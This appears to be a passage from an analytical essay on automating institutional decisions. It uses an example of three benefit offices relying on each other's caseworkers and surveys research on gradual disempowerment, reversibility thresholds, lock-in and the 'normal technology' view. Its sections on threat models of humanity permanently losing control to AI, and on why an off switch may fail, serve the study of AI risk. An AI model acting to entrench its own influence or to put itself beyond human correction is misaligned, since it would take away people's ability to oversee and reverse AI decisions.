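3. Who needs that ability: the staff who handle appeals, the reserve who would take over in a failure, and the claimants who rely on both.
4. How people will keep practising, and the evidence that it works: reserve caseworkers will decide some live claims unaided, and reviewers will check their accuracy.
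5. What will trigger a review: unaided accuracy falls below 90%, or no new recruit has learned to decide claims within two years.

This would catch the loss of skill that the American assessment misses. It would do little about distorted records or people who stop applying, so it can supplement an impact assessment but not replace one.

Such a statement would not have to protect every old routine. Yao accepts that many routines were pointless or excluded people, and would let those go. The question becomes pressing when a system affects something important, people treat its output as evidence of judgment, and those affected need a way to get reasons or a correction. Benefit decisions meet all three conditions, while a tool that drafts routine emails usually meets none.

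Yao's argument is conceptual, and no agency has yet shown whether these statements preserve any skill. The statements could easily become another form that staff copy from the previous project. The fifth part is the best protection against this, because an outsider can check whether accuracy fell below 90% and whether anybody responded.

A statement would also cover only the agency that wrote it, so an agency that plans to borrow caseworkers from a neighbouring authority in an emergency needs to ask whether that authority is still training any.

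## Whether automation across many institutions could become permanent

An authority that automates its decisions may plan to borrow caseworkers from a neighbouring authority if it ever has to go back. If the neighbour has automated too, it may have no caseworkers to lend. Each authority could have checked its own fallback carefully and still be unable to go back, because its plan relied on the other keeping its caseworkers.

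### Three offices with no one to borrow from

Suppose a benefits agency, a housing office and a student-grant office each employ 100 people who can assess a household's income. Each would need 40 of them to run an emergency service without software. In the same year, all three decide to automate and keep only ten each. The benefits agency plans to borrow the other 30 from the housing office, the housing office from the grant office, and the grant office from the benefits agency. Each plan looks sound when it is written, because the lender still has 100 trained staff.

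| Offices that have automated | Trained staff in all three | Emergency services they could run at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 3 |
| One | 210 | 3 |
| Two | 120 | 3 |
| All three | 30 | 0 |

If the three offices shared their staff, any two of them could automate and still go back. Once the third automates, the 30 people who remain cannot run even one emergency service, even if only one office's software has failed. Together the three choices are irreversible, although each office could have reversed its own if the others had not automated too.

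"Irreversible" is a slight exaggeration here, since the offices could train new people. If the number of trained staff grew by 10% a year, as in the earlier example of an agency rebuilding its workforce, it would take about 15 years to go from 30 back to 120. The loss becomes permanent only if nobody is willing or able to fund the training for that long.

Each office could prepare a careful business case and still miss the problem, because it would assume that the cost of going back depends only on its own choices, when it also depends on what the other two do. In this example, the offices could prevent the problem cheaply by keeping 14 people each instead of ten. They would then have 42 between them, enough to cover a failure at any one office. But somebody has to read all three plans together, and usually no one is assigned to do that.

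### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could displace people from the economy, government and culture until humanity permanently loses its influence over all three, without any AI system seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because voters and customers can press for what they want, and partly because institutions need people. Companies need workers and buyers, states need taxpayers and officials, and even a dictator needs guards who will obey. The researchers think this need may matter more than elections do, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

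Automation would weaken a government's financial need for its citizens' work. Suppose a government raises £80 billion a year from taxes on workers and £20 billion from taxes on company profits. A policy that cuts workers' earnings by a tenth costs it about £8 billion. If AI came to do most of the work and the two figures swapped, the same policy would cost it £2 billion, so it would have much less financial reason to avoid harming workers. The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, which are funded largely by oil or similar income and tend to depend less on their citizens.

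People who dislike the trend toward automation may still join it, because a company that keeps close human oversight may be slower and more expensive than its rivals, and a government may fear falling behind other countries. Firms and workers may also stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over, so that the skill starts to disappear before any software has replaced it.

The state might restrain companies, and public opinion might restrain the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can also run the other way, as when the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both laws and attitudes. A remedy in one area can also create a problem in another. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people become more dependent on the state at a time when it needs them less.

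People could live comfortably but have little say in what the economy produces or how the state runs, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

These premises differ greatly in how much evidence they have:

| Premise | Observed so far | Not yet observed |
|---|---|---|
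| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | States and firms rely on people, and labour has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century | Inference: this need does more than law or voting to keep institutions responsive |
| Automation weakens that need | Software has replaced officials in particular tasks | Depends on future AI: it would have to do nearly all work better or more cheaply than people |
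| AI makes institutions better at pursuing harmful incentives | Robodebt let a government pursue doubtful debts on a far larger scale | Inference: the same happens across whole economies |
| Those who hold back lose out | Companies lose business to cheaper rivals | Inference: states face the same pressure, and so do public agencies, which rarely have competitors |
| Economy, state and culture reinforce one another | Companies have used money to influence laws and opinion | Inference: these influences mostly push towards less human control |
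| The loss becomes permanent | Nothing | Depends on future AI, including security forces that need few people |

Whether automation across many institutions could become permanent depends largely on whether governments serve people because they need them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So law and voting can protect people whom the state does not need economically, at least for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that people still staff the courts, police forces and election offices that make a vote count. That is a fair answer, but it implies that the danger would arise at a much later stage of automation than any country has reached.

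### The reversibility threshold

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes a "reversibility threshold" beyond which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much compared with using AI that no institution acting in its own interest would attempt it. Until that point, institutions can still find the money and people to rebuild.

Sahoo's model tracks C, people's capacity to challenge and change AI decisions. D is the share of decisions delegated to AI, and u is 1 if people's capacity goes unused and 0 if it doesn't. Each year,

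C′ = C(1 − 0.08D − 0.09u)

In the simulations, institutions reach the threshold after about 18 years if they do nothing, and after about 25 if they adopt standard safeguards such as a register of challenges. These dates depend heavily on where the threshold is. If people delegate everything and never use their own capacity (C), it falls by 17% a year, so half is gone in under four years and nine-tenths in just over 12. Nobody has measured whether either loss is too large to recover from.

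The equation also has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can stay level or fall but never rise. Sahoo thus assumes that recovery is hard without explaining why. The rates are also doubtful. One of the studies Sahoo cites for the loss of 8% a year reportedly found losses of 10–15% a month, which would compound to more than 70% a year. Sahoo leaves the threshold's value as a research question, and Kulveit and colleagues also say that researchers still need to find tipping points.

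Dependence can also make an off switch useless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) discusses human dependence when explaining why a simple off switch may not be enough. The three offices could all stop their software within a minute, but they would then have nobody to decide who gets rent money.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who claims disempowerment is permanent has to show that no realistic way of restoring human influence remains. Delegation alone does not establish this, because people may keep the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Neither Robodebt, which Australia ended, nor Horizon, which the Post Office is replacing, comes close to this standard.

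A society might also suffer an irreversible loss simply because it automates so many actions. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, apply the formula for the chance of seeing a rare error to such losses. If each of a million automated actions has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance that at least one will do so is 63%. The formula assumes that the risks are independent, and the danger would not grow with the number of actions if the risk per action fell fast enough to compensate.

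They would therefore forbid AI from making decisions that are very hard to reverse, directly controlling critical resources, or expanding its own powers without outside approval. They prove that people would keep control under these rules, but assuming the rules hold comes close to assuming that conclusion. The rules would also not cover the three offices, where people made every decision to automate and each decision looked easy to reverse.

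All of these proposals are conceptual. Nobody has measured a reversibility threshold for one institution, let alone for a society.

### Lock-in over the long term

Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" more broadly than Arthur did. They apply it to any feature of society, such as a government's goals, that becomes extremely stable. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human mental work) could make an institution last for millions of years or longer.

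Past regimes have changed partly because rulers died, successors disagreed and subjects rebelled. A digital institution could store its goals exactly, keep many copies to correct errors, and employ AI officials who do not age. Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that such an institution would be technically feasible. It would need AI that reliably pursues the goals it is given and enough power to face no serious rival, and a government that buys benefits software has neither.

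A milder form of lock-in could happen more easily. Sahoo worries that systems built with the values of 2026 could still be allocating resources in 2050, after people's views have changed. If Dutch officials had built software around their view of girls who could sew, and nobody could later change it, the software might still be cutting student grants.

Keeping options open has option value for a whole society. Later generations will know more than the present one, perhaps about ethics as well as technology, so it is worth leaving them free to choose differently.

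But some commitments seem better if they are permanent. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish its protection of human dignity, and few people would want to reopen that question every few years. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill noted the paradox that a society may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse and more complete lock-in.

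Permanent rules can protect injustice as well as justice. The US Constitution, for example, stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and barred any earlier amendment of that clause. The safest rules to make permanent are probably those that let people change other rules, such as free elections and the right to appeal. A permanent right to have a person reconsider a refused benefit claim would limit what a future government could automate, but it would also preserve a way to discover mistakes in the automation.

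### The case that institutions will adapt

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic measures. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, but only over decades. Electric generators were in use for nearly 40 years before factories got much benefit from them, because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs.

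Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes are costly. They had studied about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about people, such as forecasting which children are at risk of abuse. Most used decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that don't show up in testing. One hospital program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Its training data had included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could partly rely on doctors' diagnoses.

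Given time, institutions can respond to problems. American steamboat, meatpacking and mining companies once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the costs. After the Flash Crash, regulators introduced circuit breakers. The driverless-car company Cruise expanded aggressively and lost its licence, while its more cautious competitor Waymo took the lead. This is direct evidence against the premise that careful organisations lose to less careful ones, at least where the public can see who caused a crash.

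Societies have also absorbed a great deal of automation. Most people once did manual labour, and when machines took it over, people moved into other work, including running the machines. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do, monitoring it and auditing it. They think market forces will drive most of this change, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

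Law and consent give institutions further reasons to keep people involved. A court can overturn an unlawful automated decision even if automation saved money, and public bodies have already cancelled dozens of automated systems. Governments also save a great deal of money when citizens obey the law willingly, which they are more likely to do if they think decisions made under it are fair.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, adds that the gradual disempowerment argument contains only reinforcing loops. People who lose work or influence usually resist, which creates a balancing loop. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Countries with different laws and welfare systems will probably also automate in different ways, which makes a single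 worldwide outcome less likely. The warning itself might also be self-defeating, in Merton's sense, if it leads people to prevent what it predicts.

I would not rely too heavily on the machine-breakers, though, because the machines stayed. Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had little lasting effect, and warns of survivorship bias. The fact that societies escaped past technological dangers does not guarantee that they will escape the next one.

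Slow adoption also offers only limited reassurance, because gradual disempowerment is itself slow, and 20 years is long enough for most of an agency's experienced caseworkers to leave. The evidence that adoption is slow is also getting old. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but only for 0.5–3.5% of working hours. That is weak evidence about use at the end of 2026.

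They also concede that social media companies raced to make their feeds more compelling and that regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to prove what a feed has done to anyone. Lost skills and unclaimed benefits are similarly hard to trace. They accept that if a person has to approve every automated decision, either the approval becomes a rubber stamp or the system loses out to a less safe one, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues say about competition. They propose relying on other kinds of control, such as audits and automatic limits.

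Their preferred policy is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They later wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they should have made clearer that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophes. But in their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call governments' record on resilience "underwhelming". Their case for optimism depends on institutions building resilience, which by their own account has mostly not happened yet.

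### Evidence that would favour each side

Good economic figures cannot settle the disagreement, because both sides can expect healthy wages now. According to the 2026 essay, American growth has been average and unemployment below 5%, as one would expect of a normal technology. But in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before full automation.

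Other measures would separate them better. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest tracking the speed of adoption, and Sahoo suggests counting how often people challenge AI recommendations. A fall in challenges could just mean that decisions have improved, so somebody also has to audit the decisions.

| What to measure | Would favour permanence | Would favour correction |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption in high-stakes decisions | It outruns regulators' ability to respond | It waits for evidence of safety |
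| Withdrawal of harmful systems | It gets slower and more expensive over the years | It gets quicker and cheaper |
| Organisations that keep strong human oversight | They lose customers or funding | They keep up or lead |
| Governments that rely less on taxing work | They pay less attention to voters | They stay as responsive as before |
| Challenges to automated decisions | They fall while audits find as many errors | They rise and fall with the errors |
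| Several institutions switching off together | They cannot restore their services | They can |

Most of these would take years to show a trend, but institutions could test the last one now by rehearsing a shared failure on paper and naming the people each would call. The three offices could do this in an afternoon and would find that they were all relying on the same 30 people.
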